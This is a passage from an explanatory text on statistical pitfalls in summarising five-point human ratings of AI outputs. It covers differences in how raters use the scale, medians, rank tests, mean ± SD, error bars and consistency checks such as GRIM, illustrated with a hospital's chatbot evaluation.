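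### When raters use the same scale differently

Averaging several people's ratings also assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing to each of them, but raters differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in how harshly they rate.

Suppose three physicians rate two chatbots. One gives the first chatbot a 5 and the second a 1, while the other two each give the first a 3 and the second a 4. The first chatbot has a mean of 3.67 and the second a mean of 3.0, although two of the three physicians prefer the second. The physician who gave the 5 and the 1 may have seen a huge difference, or may simply like to use the whole scale. If a researcher rescaled the ratings so that every physician had the same spread, the second chatbot would have the higher mean. But rescaling assumes that all three physicians saw equally large differences, and the researcher can't confirm that from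 the ratings.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on Craig Boutilier's proof that averaging across people is sound if everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst and on the value of each. In machine translation, researchers can come close to meeting this condition by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation, but there is no single best story to show them. The hospital's item is closer to translation, because specialists could write a fully accurate answer and a dangerously wrong one for each question.

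Larroulet Philippi notes that differences in how people use a scale bias a comparison only if they vary systematically between the groups being compared. This would happen if raters who use the whole scale mostly favoured one chatbot, or if different people rated each condition, as with the fourth topic in the dementia study. In a large panel, raters who use the whole scale will often favour different chatbots, so their effects on the averages partly cancel out, but in a panel of three, one such rater can decide the result.

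### Asking which system is better

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose replacing average ratings of single texts with system-level probabilistic assessment. A person reads several texts from two systems and then estimates the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the first system is the better writer. Each person decides how to weigh a brilliant story against a terrible one. Someone who would never use a system that sometimes produces offensive text can answer accordingly, whereas an average rating might hide the offensive text.

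Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried this in 2022 with GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020. Ninety online workers each read stories for five prompts, written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3 (from smallest to largest, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci). The workers rated the stories on a five-point scale and also compared the systems directly. Based on earlier papers, the researchers expected each model to do better than the next smaller one, people to do better than Ada, and people and Davinci to do equally well.

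| Comparison | Expected winner | Estimated chance that the first is better | Mean rating of the first minus the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and people | People | 42.0% (significant at 10%) | −0.82 (significant at 1%) |
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage | 68.8% (significant at 1%) | 0.64 (significant at 1%) |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie | 63.0% (significant at 1%) | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci | 57.5% (significant at 1%) | 0.24 (not significant) |
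| People and Davinci | Neither | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 (significant at 10%) |

At the paper's 10% significance level, the direct comparisons matched all five expectations and the five-point ratings matched only two. At the more common 5% level, the direct comparisons would match four and the ratings three. The ratings also put the four models in the expected order, though two of the differences were not significant. They separated Ada from people more clearly than the direct comparisons did.

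Ethayarajh and Jurafsky deny that the ratings merely lacked precision, because they calculate that all their tests had almost complete power to detect differences of the size they observed. This is hard to reconcile with the table, since the observed differences would have been significant in tests with that much power.

The expectations are open to doubt. It was reasonable in 2022 to guess that larger models write better stories, but nobody had established this for these prompts and readers. The expected tie between people and Davinci rested on a study in which readers could not tell which texts came from a machine, but readers can still like one kind of text more without knowing its origin. The workers may have preferred Davinci's stories, in which case the ratings were right and the direct comparisons missed the difference. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of a tie.

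In a second experiment, which had a clearer right answer, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky gave the image generator DALL-E either a normal prompt or one with its words scrambled. People correctly judged the images from normal prompts to be better. The experiment was designed to study the researchers' own method and did not compare that method with ratings. People who had seen only one image from each system were surprisingly confident, apparently because they did not imagine how much the images could vary. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend at least four examples from each system.

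Direct comparison has drawbacks for a study like the hospital's. It shows how likely one chatbot is to be better, but not how much better it is, so a trivial improvement that everyone notices would score close to 100%. The result is also still an average over people. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard probabilities as comparable between people, but a cautious physician may write 60% where a bolder colleague with the same opinion writes 90%.

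## What the median keeps and loses when ratings are skewed

Researchers who are wary of averaging five-point ratings often report the median instead. Amidei and colleagues recommend the median or the mode for single items, and mention percentages. Renumbering the categories doesn't change which one holds the middle rating, and a few extreme ratings hardly move it. If the hospital's five physicians rate an answer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the mean is 4.8 and the median is 5. If the first physician gives a 1 instead of a 4, the mean falls to 4.2 but the median is still 5.

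This is an advantage if she misread the answer. But if she was the only one to notice a dangerous dose, the median doesn't reflect the most important rating on the panel.

Some researchers use a statistical test to choose between the mean and the median. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* reports medians for most of its results because a Shapiro–Wilk test showed that the data did not follow a bell curve. Five-point ratings never follow one exactly, since they take only five values, and the right summary depends on the research question, which the test does not address. In that study, the median share of matching pairs among three experts was 1.00, with an interquartile range from 0.33 to 1.00. Three experts can only produce shares of 0, 0.33 or 1, so the experts were unanimous on at least half of the multiple-choice questions and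 not unanimous on at least a quarter. The median and interquartile range do not show that no two experts agreed on 8% of the questions.

### Ratings that crowd the top of the scale

Ratings of AI outputs are often skewed, with most at 4 or 5 and a few lower. This can produce a ceiling effect, in which the scale has too little room at the top to show that one output is better than another.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recommend decisions for business problems. Sixteen practising managers rated its answers to ten of the problems from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same answers, and the researchers compared its scores with the managers' averages.

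| Quality | Managers' mean | Claude's mean | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to constraints | 4.66 | 3.20 | 0.898 |
| Actionability | 4.61 | 4.10 | 0.530 |
| Agreement with the decision | 4.59 | 3.50 | 0.700 |
| Quality of justification | 4.45 | 3.30 | 0.915 |

The managers' overall mean was 4.58, which is 0.42 below the maximum. Every rating under 5 is at least one point below the maximum, so at most 42% of the 640 ratings can have been under 5, and their median must be 5. The same reasoning gives a median of 5 for each of the first three qualities, so medians could not have distinguished them. A rating of 2 or lower is at least three points below the maximum, so up to 14% of the ratings could have been that low, but neither the mean nor the median shows whether any were.

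The managers' ratings also left little room for improvement. Their mean for following constraints could have risen by only 0.34, even if Gemini had followed every constraint perfectly. Claude's mean rating for the same quality rose by 1.38, from 3.15 to 4.53, when the researchers replaced ambiguous instructions with clear ones across the study's 30 problems. Claude scored the answers the managers rated more than a point lower on average, so the managers' high ratings are not firm evidence that those answers were good. Either the managers were lenient or Claude was strict, and the study has no independent standard to show which.

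The managers hardly agreed on which answers were better. The average rank correlation between two managers was 0.158, and individual pairs ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. Ratings so close together leave little variation to correlate. The managers' averages still contained some information, since Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with them. Ozturk Birim and colleagues contrast this with the 0.158 between managers, but an average of 16 people is much more reliable than one person's ratings. If every pair of managers had a correlation of 0.158, each manager would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. Claude's correlation is still higher than that, but by less than the published comparison suggests. If the researchers had used medians instead of averages, many of the answers would probably have tied at 5, leaving few differences to compare with Claude's scores.

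Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute the weak result for actionability to a ceiling effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the managers rated adherence to constraints even higher and Claude matched their ranking closely. It may matter more that Claude's own scores were nearest the top for actionability. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on ten answers.

### Different panels with the same median

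Suppose five physicians all give one answer a 4, and give another answer 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5. The median is 4 for both, although two of the five found the second answer unacceptable. The mean does differ, at 4.0 for the first answer and 3.2 for the second.

The median can also depend heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of the physicians the hospital might recruit would give an answer a 4 and the other 40% would give it a 2. A panel of three has a median of 4 if at least two of its members come from the larger group, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. The same calculation for other panels gives the following results.

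| Raters on the panel | Median of 4 | Median of 3 | Median of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% | 0% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 34.6% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 0% | 15.4% |

Two hospitals with panels of three could easily publish medians of 4 and 2 for the same answer. A panel of 25 is more likely to get a median of 4, but that result is no more informative, because it still doesn't show that 40% of physicians would disagree that the answer is accurate.

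About a third of the four-person panels have a median of 3, a rating that none of these physicians would give. An even number of ratings has no single middle one, so the median is usually the midpoint of the middle two, which is also how a panel gets a median of 4.5. Taking a midpoint is averaging, and it assumes equal steps between the categories just as the mean does. If "agree" counted as 5 instead of 4, the midpoint between "disagree" and "agree" would be 3.5 instead of 3. A researcher who chose the median to avoid assuming equal steps therefore still assumes them whenever the middle two ratings differ. Jentsch and Leucht (2014), in *Bootstrapping Sample Quantiles of Discrete Data*, use the lower of the two middle values instead, which is always a value that someone chose. Under that rule, an even split between 2 and 4 has a median of 2.

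### Why intervals for medians jump

The median of data with only a few possible values may never settle, even as the sample grows. Jentsch and Leucht show this with a fair coin, counting heads as 0 and tails as 1. The median is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, however many flips there are. The same happens with ratings if exactly half of all possible raters would choose a given category or a lower one. With a small panel, a nearly even split has much the same effect.

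This is also a problem for the bootstrap, a common way of estimating uncertainty. The researcher draws a new panel at random from the existing ratings, allowing repeats, and takes its median. She repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the medians. With an odd number of raters, both ends of that range must be ratings that someone gave.

For the panel that gave 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5, about 32% of the redrawn panels have a median of 1 and another 32% have a median of 5, so the 95% interval covers the whole scale. For the panel of five 4s, every redrawn panel is identical, so the interval runs from 4 to 4, which implies more certainty than five ratings can provide.

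Small changes in method can also move the ends of the interval by a full category. If nine physicians give two 3s, five 4s and two 5s, about 3% of the redrawn panels have a median of 3 and 3% have a median of 5. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, so it runs from 3 to 5, while a 90% interval cuts off 5% and contains only 4. *Is there a significant difference?* gives an example in which the median answer rises from "agree" to "strongly agree", an estimated change of 1 with a 95% interval from −1 to 1.

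More data does not always fix the problem. For the fair coin, about half of the bootstrap samples should have a median of 0. Jentsch and Leucht prove that, even when the original sample is very large, the share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One of their remedies is to draw fewer values each time than the original sample contains. Another is to use the mid-quantile, which is based on a continuous line through the categories, so a median can fall between them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Upper- and Lower-Quantile Functions with an Emphasis on Discrete Populations*, object that smoothing the data this way describes a different population, and propose a pair of interpolated quantiles as upper and lower bounds.

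Interpolating the median makes it depend on the distances between categories again. For the physicians, of whom 60% chose 4 and 40% chose 2, the mid-quantile median is 3.2, the same as their mean. The two are always equal when people use only two categories.

### What the Mann–Whitney test compares

Researchers who report medians often add a Mann–Whitney test, another name for the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, and describe its result as a difference between medians. In general it is not, because the test compares individual ratings across the two groups. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, gives the quantity that it actually tests. If *X* and *Y* are ratings drawn at random from the two groups, the question is whether

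P(*X* < *Y*) + ½ P(*X* = *Y*) = 0.5.

This means that a rating from the second group should be higher than one from the first as often as it is lower, with ties counting half. Two comparisons with the panel 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 show that this condition has little to do with medians.

| Second panel | Medians | Chance that the second panel's rating is higher, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 and 4 | 0.82 |
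| 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 and 3 | 0.50 |

The first pair has equal medians, but the test would find a clear difference given enough ratings in the same proportions. The second pair has different medians, but the test would find no difference. *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians* (Hart, 2001) explains that the test can be read as a comparison of medians when the two sets of values have the same shape and differ only by a shift. Skewed ratings seldom meet that condition, because a group with ratings closer to the top of the scale also has a narrower spread. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* recommends reporting the probability itself instead of medians. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (2026) points out that the Brunner–Munzel test, a relative of the Mann–Whitney test, does not compare medians either.

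Hart adds that the test can detect differences in spread. In a simulation, Grendár drew 1,000 values from each of two bell curves with the same centre but very different spreads, and repeated this 10,000 times. The difference in spread did not shift the estimated probability, which averaged 0.5, but the estimates varied more than the test's usual formula allows. With that much variation, a test at the 5% level would come out significant about 11% of the time. Some of the significant results would therefore reflect the difference in spread, although neither group tends to have higher values.

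The hospital could not use the Mann–Whitney test in any case, because the same physicians rate both chatbots and the test assumes two separate groups. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the version for paired ratings, and it ranks the differences between each physician's two ratings by size. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) warns that it also assumes these differences are symmetrical around their centre, and that without symmetry it can give a significant result when the average difference is zero. If four out of every five physicians rate the first chatbot one point higher and the fifth rates it four points lower, the differences average zero. In a large enough panel, the test would still find a significant difference in favour of the first chatbot, because the many small gains would outweigh the few large losses. The hospital might then prefer that chatbot even though a fifth of its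 physicians rated it 1 and the other 5.

### The t-test and the Mann–Whitney test on five-point items

de Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, compared the Mann–Whitney test with the t-test, which compares means. They defined 14 patterns of five-point ratings, some piled up at one end, some peaked in the middle and some split between the ends. They then drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each combination of patterns and counted how often each test missed a real difference.

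For most combinations the two tests did about equally well. These are some of the exceptions.

| Patterns compared | Ratings per group | Missed by t-test | Missed by Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% fives and 90% fives, each with a tail of lower ratings | 10 | 75% | 69% |
| The same | 30 | 35% | 22% |
| 60% fives, and a split of 45% ones and 45% fives | 10 | 48% | 69% |
| The same | 30 | 4% | 30% |
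| 50% threes, and a mixture with 15% ones and 40% fives | 200 | 71% | 9% |

The first comparison is the most like a study with a ceiling effect. Both patterns have a median of 5, although one has 50% more fives than the other. With ten ratings per group, both the t-test and the Mann–Whitney test would usually miss the difference. The Mann–Whitney test does somewhat better here, as it generally did with skewed or peaked ratings. The t-test was better when one group was strongly split between the two ends of the scale.

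In the last comparison, the means are close (3.54 and 3.70), so the t-test usually finds no significant difference. The Mann–Whitney test nearly always finds one, because a random rating from the mixture is higher than one from the other group 59% of the time, counting ties as half. But 20% of the mixture's ratings are 1s or 2s, compared with 5% in the other group, so a hospital worried about dangerous answers might choose the other group even though it ranks lower on the Mann–Whitney test.

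When both samples came from the same pattern, neither test gave a false alarm more than 8% of the time, against a target of 5%. De Winter and Dodou conclude that researchers need not worry about finding differences that aren't there. This applies only to identical patterns and independent ratings, so it doesn't cover groups with equal means but different spreads, or the hospital's 100 ratings, which come from only five people. The simulations also had at least five ratings in each group. With three in each, the exact Mann–Whitney test cannot reach the 5% level, because the p-value is 0.10 even when every rating in one group is higher than every rating in the other.

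Some evidence favours reporting the mean. *Multipoint scales* examined two series of usability studies and found that differences between means tracked the significance levels of statistical tests better than differences between medians did, whether or not the tests used ranks. It argues that this matters because managers act on the size of a reported difference, so a large one should come with strong evidence. The result is not surprising, since both kinds of test respond to all the ratings, while the median responds only to the middle. It is a good argument against reporting differences between medians alone, but it does not make the mean a good description of a divided panel.

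### Figures to report beside a median

Several simple additions can recover what a median leaves out. The four panels below all have a median of 4.

| Ratings | Interquartile range | Share at 4 or above | Share at 2 or below | Number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 (4 to 4) | 100% | 0% | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 |
| 1, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0 (4 to 4) | 80% | 20% | 1, 0, 0, 3, 1 |
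| 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 2 (3 to 5) | 60% | 0% | 0, 0, 2, 1, 2 |
| 1, 1, 4, 5, 5 | 4 (1 to 5) | 60% | 40% | 2, 0, 0, 1, 2 |

The interquartile range is the most common addition to the median, and it shows the deep split in the last panel. It does not reflect the single 1 in the second panel, because it covers only the middle half of the ratings. It is even less useful when ratings are near the top of the scale. If more than three quarters of the ratings are 5s, the median is 5 and the interquartile range is zero, whatever the remaining raters chose.

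The share of physicians who rate an answer 4 or above measures acceptance, and the share who rate it 2 or below measures rejection. The hospital needs both, since the last two panels have the same share of acceptances and only one has any rejections. The shares don't depend on the distances between categories, and they stabilize as the panel grows, even where the median keeps changing. Jentsch and Leucht make a similar point about coins. Five heads in nine flips and eight heads in nine have the same median, but the proportion of heads distinguishes them.

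With five raters, one person changes a share by 20 percentage points. A strict physician's 3 may also express the same opinion as a lenient colleague's 4, and a researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing the ratings can choose the one that makes her system look best. Shares also can't show disagreement that is absent from the panel. If 60% of all physicians would give a text a 4 and 40% would give it a 2, 28% of three-person panels would be unanimous. In the other 72%, the two shares would show the split but the median would not.

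From the five counts, a reader can work out everything else in the table, including the median, the mean and both shares. The reader can also calculate the share above or below any other cut-off, or try a different spacing of the categories. For the managers' 640 ratings, giving five counts for each of the four qualities would take only twenty numbers and would show whether the share of 1s and 2s was nearer to 14% or to zero.

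## What mean ± standard deviation says about a handful of ratings

Papers that don't report how many raters chose each of the five scores often give a mean and an SD instead. Those two numbers are enough to draw a bell curve, but not to recover a handful of five-point ratings, because very different sets of ratings can have the same mean and SD.

### Three panels with one summary

Suppose six physicians rate three of the chatbots' answers.

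| Ratings | What happened | Mean ± SD | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | The panel split evenly | 3.00 ± 1.10 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | One physician objected strongly | 3.00 ± 1.10 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5 | One physician was enthusiastic | 3.00 ± 1.10 | 3 |

For the answer with the strong objector, the ratings add up to 18, so the mean is 3. The differences from the mean are −2, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6. Dividing by 5 gives 1.2, and the square root of that is the SD, 1.10. In the split panel, all six ratings are one point from the mean, so the squares again add up to 6 and the SD is the same. Squaring makes one difference of two points count as much as four differences of one point. It also removes the minus signs, so an objector and an enthusiast who are equally far from the mean add the same amount to the sum.

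The hospital would want to respond differently to each panel. It should ask the objector whether she found a dangerous error, and ask the split panel whether they all understood the statement the same way. No other set of six ratings gives 3.00 ± 1.10, so a reader who knows the number of raters can narrow the possibilities to these three but can't tell which one it was.

Even with three ratings, the mean and SD can be ambiguous. The sets 1, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 5 both give 3.00 ± 1.73, although two of the three physicians accept the answer in the first set and two reject it in the second. Five raters can produce 126 different sets of ratings, ignoring who gave which rating. For 79 of these, a reader could work out all five ratings from the mean and SD. The other 47 share their mean and SD with at least one other set.

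### How the ends of the scale limit the SD

No rating can lie outside the scale, so the possible SDs depend on the mean. For any rating *x* from 1 to 5, the product (*x* − 1)(5 − *x*) is zero or more, which means that *x*² is at most 6*x* − 5. Averaging over all the ratings and subtracting the square of their mean *m* gives

variance ≤ 6*m* − 5 − *m*² = (*m* − 1)(5 − *m*).

For ratings with a mean of *m*, the largest possible SD is √((*m* − 1)(5 − *m*)) when the SD is calculated by dividing by the number of ratings. This is 2.0 for a mean of 3, 1.7 for a mean of 4 and 1.2 for a mean of 4.6. A panel reaches the limit only if every rating is a 1 or a 5.

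Ignoring order, only five combinations of ten ratings average 4.6. The SDs below are calculated with a divisor of 9 instead of 10, which raises the largest possible SD for this mean from 1.20 to 1.26.

| Ratings | SD |
|---|---|
| Six 5s and four 4s | 0.52 |
| Seven 5s, two 4s and a 3 | 0.70 |
| Eight 5s and two 3s | 0.84 |
| Eight 5s, a 4 and a 2 | 0.97 |
| Nine 5s and a 1 | 1.26 |

An SD just under 1 would be unremarkable for ten ratings with a mean of 3, since their SD can be as high as 2.11. With a mean of 4.6, it means that one physician disagreed that the answer was accurate.

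A small SD near the top of the scale is also weak evidence that raters share an opinion. Suppose raters' underlying judgements follow a bell curve with an SD of 1, and they report the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. The ratings have an SD of 1.01 if the judgements average 3, but an SD of 0.63 and a mean of 4.62 if the judgements average 5. The raters differ equally in both cases, but a ceiling effect hides part of the difference in the second. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, warn that low SDs at the ends of a scale may come from this effect rather than from agreement.

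The SD can vary more in the middle of the scale, where it can distinguish words or texts with the same mean. In one dataset that Taylor and colleagues examined, people used a seven-point scale to rate how male or female words seemed. Words such as "name" and "occurrence" averaged about 4 with low SDs, because most people found them neutral. "Bridegroom" also averaged about 4 but had a high SD, apparently because some people responded to "bride" and others to "groom".

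In ratings of how concrete words are, the standard deviation was highest for words with averages near the middle of the scale. The psychologist Lewis Pollock argued in 2018 that such averages mostly come from some people choosing 1 and others choosing 5. Taylor and colleagues reply that ratings can split this way even when opinions are not split. If raters use 1 and 5 for wide ranges of judgement and 2, 3 and 4 for narrow ones, small differences of opinion can put them at opposite ends of the scale.

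The limits of the scale also make the ± sign misleading. If five physicians rate an answer 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the result is 4.6 ± 0.9, which suggests a range from 3.7 to 5.5. That range extends half a point past the top of the scale and leaves out the 3, the only rating below 5.

### Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval

The number after "±" may not be an SD. For example, the ratings 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3.6, and papers could report them in three ways.

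| Reported as | Number after the sign | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 ± 1.1 | Standard deviation | 1.14 |
| 3.6 ± 0.5 | Standard error | 1.14 ÷ √5 = 0.51 |
| 3.6 ± 1.4 | Half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 2.78 × 0.51 = 1.42 |

Unlike the SD, the standard error describes how much the mean would vary if the hospital repeated the study with new raters of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of such studies. The multiplier is 2.78 because five ratings give a poor estimate of the SD, and it falls towards 1.96 with more ratings. With 100 independent ratings and the same SD, the standard error would be 0.11, but the physicians would disagree as much as before.

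Scientists have no common convention for the ± sign or for the error bars that represent it in graphs. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012. In that review, 49% of error bars showed the standard error, 42% showed the standard deviation, 5% were unexplained, and only one bar showed a 95% confidence interval.

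AI developers' benchmark results have the same problem. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that most developers who drew error bars used one standard error, and that many labelled them poorly or not at all. Scale AI, for example, published means with an unexplained ± sign and described the number only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. Arawjo looked at recent examples, not a systematic sample, so the findings don't show how common the problem is.

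A reader can sometimes use arithmetic to rule out one meaning of the number after ±. If five physicians each give one whole-number rating and the mean is 3.6, the ratings cannot all be equal. The smallest possible spread comes from ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which have an SD of 0.55. If a paper reports 3.6 ± 0.2 for this panel, the 0.2 cannot be the SD, though it could be the standard error.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to state whether an error bar is an SD or a standard error, how they calculated it, and which source of variation it covers. It also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, as in 4.6 ± 0.9, which reaches 5.5 on a five-point scale. Authors must include a completed checklist with their paper, but reviewers do not reject a paper merely because its authors answer "no" to a question.

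### Spread over raters, answers or runs

Even a correctly labelled SD is hard to interpret if the paper does not say which values it covers. Suppose three physicians each rate three answers. In one study, the physicians differ, with one rating every answer 2, another 3 and the third 4. In another, the answers differ, with all three physicians giving one answer a 2, another a 3 and the third a 4.

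| SD calculated over | Physicians differ | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| All nine ratings | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| The three physicians' averages | 1.00 | 0 |
| The three answers' averages | 0 | 1.00 |

Both studies could report 3.00 ± 0.87, even though the physicians agree perfectly in the study where the answers differ. A reader might mistake that SD for moderate disagreement between physicians. If a paper instead reports the SD of the answers' averages, it is zero in the study where the physicians differ most.

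Ratings can also vary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the hospital puts its ten questions to one chatbot three times, and the five physicians' ratings average 3.58, 3.60 and 3.62 in the three runs. "3.60 ± 0.02" would correctly describe how little the average changes from run to run, but individual ratings could still range from 1 to 5 in every run, and the same question could get a good answer in one run and a dangerous one in the next.

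The NeurIPS checklist's examples of variation come from training and testing models, such as the random numbers used to start training. For human ratings, authors would need to state which raters, outputs and runs the SD covers. An SD calculated over all the ratings together also includes any differences between conditions, and does not show which condition did badly.

### What readers take from the sign

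Hofman and colleagues tested how the choice between standard errors and SDs affects readers. They asked more than 2,300 online participants to imagine a contest with a prize for sliding a boulder furthest over ice. An ordinary boulder slid 100 metres on average, and a special one 104 metres. The SD of single slides was about 15 metres, so the special boulder would beat the ordinary one only 57% of the time. Some participants saw error bars based on the standard error, and others saw bars based on the SD.

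The bars based on the standard error were much shorter, because the researchers had calculated them from 1,000 slides of each boulder. Participants who saw them were willing to pay more for the special boulder and overestimated its advantage. In another experiment, Hofman and colleagues drew the short bars on a wider axis. This reduced participants' errors, but not as much as showing bars based on the SD or an animation of individual slides.

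In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that experts make the same mistake. In similar experiments, medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty overestimated the effects of treatments when a graph showed only the uncertainty of the mean. They judged the effects more accurately when it also showed how much individual outcomes varied.

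Both sets of experiments used graphs, so a ± sign in a table may have a weaker or stronger effect, but the same problem applies to ratings. If two chatbots average 3.9 and 3.6, each with an SD of 1.1, the difference relative to the spread is about the same as for the two boulders. With 50 independent ratings for each chatbot, the standard error of each mean would be 0.16. Readers who see "3.9 ± 0.16" and "3.6 ± 0.16" could conclude that nearly every answer from the first chatbot is better.

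Readers can also wrongly conclude from overlapping ranges that two systems do not differ. Separate means and SDs do not show which ratings came from the same person. Suppose five physicians rate one chatbot's answer 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 and, in the same order, rate another's 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The summaries, 3.6 ± 1.1 and 2.6 ± 1.1, overlap widely, but every physician rated the first chatbot exactly one point higher. If the physicians had instead rated the second chatbot 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, both summaries would stay the same, but one physician would prefer the second chatbot and another would rate the two equally.

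Hofman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers from psychology, neuroscience and medicine positioned error bars on a graph. Most did not understand how overlap relates to statistical significance or why study design matters. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) lists another common error, treating every value within an error bar as equally likely. Someone who reads 3.0 ± 1.1 this way would expect many ratings near 3, but the split panel has none.

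### Means that cannot occur

Five whole-number ratings cannot average 3.7, because their mean must be a multiple of 0.2. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this observation into a general check, whose name stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". It has three steps:

1. Multiply the reported mean by the number of ratings and round to the nearest whole number. For a mean of 3.45 from five ratings, 17.25 becomes 17.
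2. Divide that whole number by the number of ratings, which gives 3.40.
3. Round to as many decimal places as the paper does. If the result differs from the published mean, the mean is impossible.

A mean of 3.45 would be possible if the five physicians had each rated four answers, since 20 ratings totaling 69 average exactly 3.45. The *SurveyWeave* study's mean of 4.28 for 25 ratings is also possible, because ratings totaling 107 would produce it.

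Brown and Heathers applied the check to 260 psychology articles that contained the word "Likert", published in three leading journals between 2011 and 2015. Only 71 had suitable data and samples small enough to test. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean or percentage, and 16 had many such errors or had them in several places. They then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with more serious problems. For nine articles, they obtained the data or enough information to check the figures, and they confirmed reporting errors in all nine.

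The causes Brown and Heathers found were mostly ordinary mistakes. Some papers gave the wrong number of participants or ignored missing answers. One author copied the wrong numbers from the statistical software. In another case, a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, so the mean and SD of one condition became data points in the next. These nine cases may not be typical, since researchers with something to hide would be less likely to share their data. One apparent inconsistency was also a mistake by Brown and Heathers, who had not noticed that the score combined several items.

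A failed check therefore shows that the mean is inconsistent with the description of the data, and either could be wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each participant had given one rating and, on that basis, found several means impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible.

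The check also depends on the number of decimal places reported. With 16 ratings, a mean of 3.4 is possible because 3.375 rounds to it, but a mean of 3.40 is not. If a paper drops final zeros, the reader cannot tell whether 3.4 was rounded to one decimal or two. A two-decimal mean always passes with 100 or more ratings, and a one-decimal mean always passes with ten or more, so the check is useful for one-decimal means only when there are fewer than ten ratings.

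A related check, GRIMMER, also tests whether the SD is possible, so it can find problems even when the mean passes. For example, ten ratings with a mean of 4.6 cannot have an SD of 0.9 if the software divided by 9, because the nearest possible values are 0.84 and 0.97. If it divided by 10, eight 5s, a 4 and a 2 would give 0.92, which rounds to 0.9. A reader who doesn't know which divisor was used could suspect an error where there is none.

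### Reconstructing the ratings

Other methods work backwards from a summary to the ratings that could have produced it. SPRITE generates random datasets that match a published mean and SD. CORVIDS lists every matching dataset but can take a very long time. CLOSURE, a newer algorithm by Nathanael Larigaldie, does the same job much faster and is available in the free software package *unsum* (Jung, 2026). If the ratings are whole numbers and CLOSURE finds no match, the mean, the SD, the number of ratings or the stated ends of the scale must be wrong.

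For six ratings summarised as 3.00 ± 1.10, such a search would return the three panels at the start of this section. Larger samples usually have far more solutions. The *unsum* demonstration finds 5,359 possible datasets for 130 ratings with a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9.

All of those datasets nevertheless show a sharply divided group. On average, they contain about 67 ratings of 1, 48 of 5 and only 15 in between. By the formula, the SD cannot exceed 1.98 when the mean is 2.7, and it can come close to that limit only if nearly everyone chooses 1 or 5. A very high SD can therefore reveal the shape of the ratings even when it does not identify each one. A moderate SD such as 1.10 is consistent with more shapes.

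The list of solutions does not show which dataset is most likely. Treating all 5,359 as equally probable would be an assumption about how people choose ratings, and the summary contains no evidence for it.

### What the five counts add

The mean and SD are still worth reporting because they take little space and researchers need them for meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) lists support for meta-analyses among the benefits of transparent statistical reporting.

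To combine studies that used different scales, a meta-analyst often divides the difference between two means by the SD. For two chatbots with mean ratings of 3.9 and 3.6 and an SD of 1.1, the result is 0.27. If the paper gives "± 0.16" without a label and the analyst mistakes that standard error for an SD, the result is 1.9, about seven times too large. If the paper also reported how many ratings fell at each of the five points, the analyst could calculate the SD from those counts.

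The hospital could add the counts for ratings 1 to 5 in brackets. The split panel becomes 3.00 ± 1.10 (0, 3, 0, 3, 0), and the panel with the strong objector becomes 3.00 ± 1.10 (1, 0, 3, 2, 0). The counts add five digits per panel, remove the ambiguity, and make the GRIM check unnecessary.

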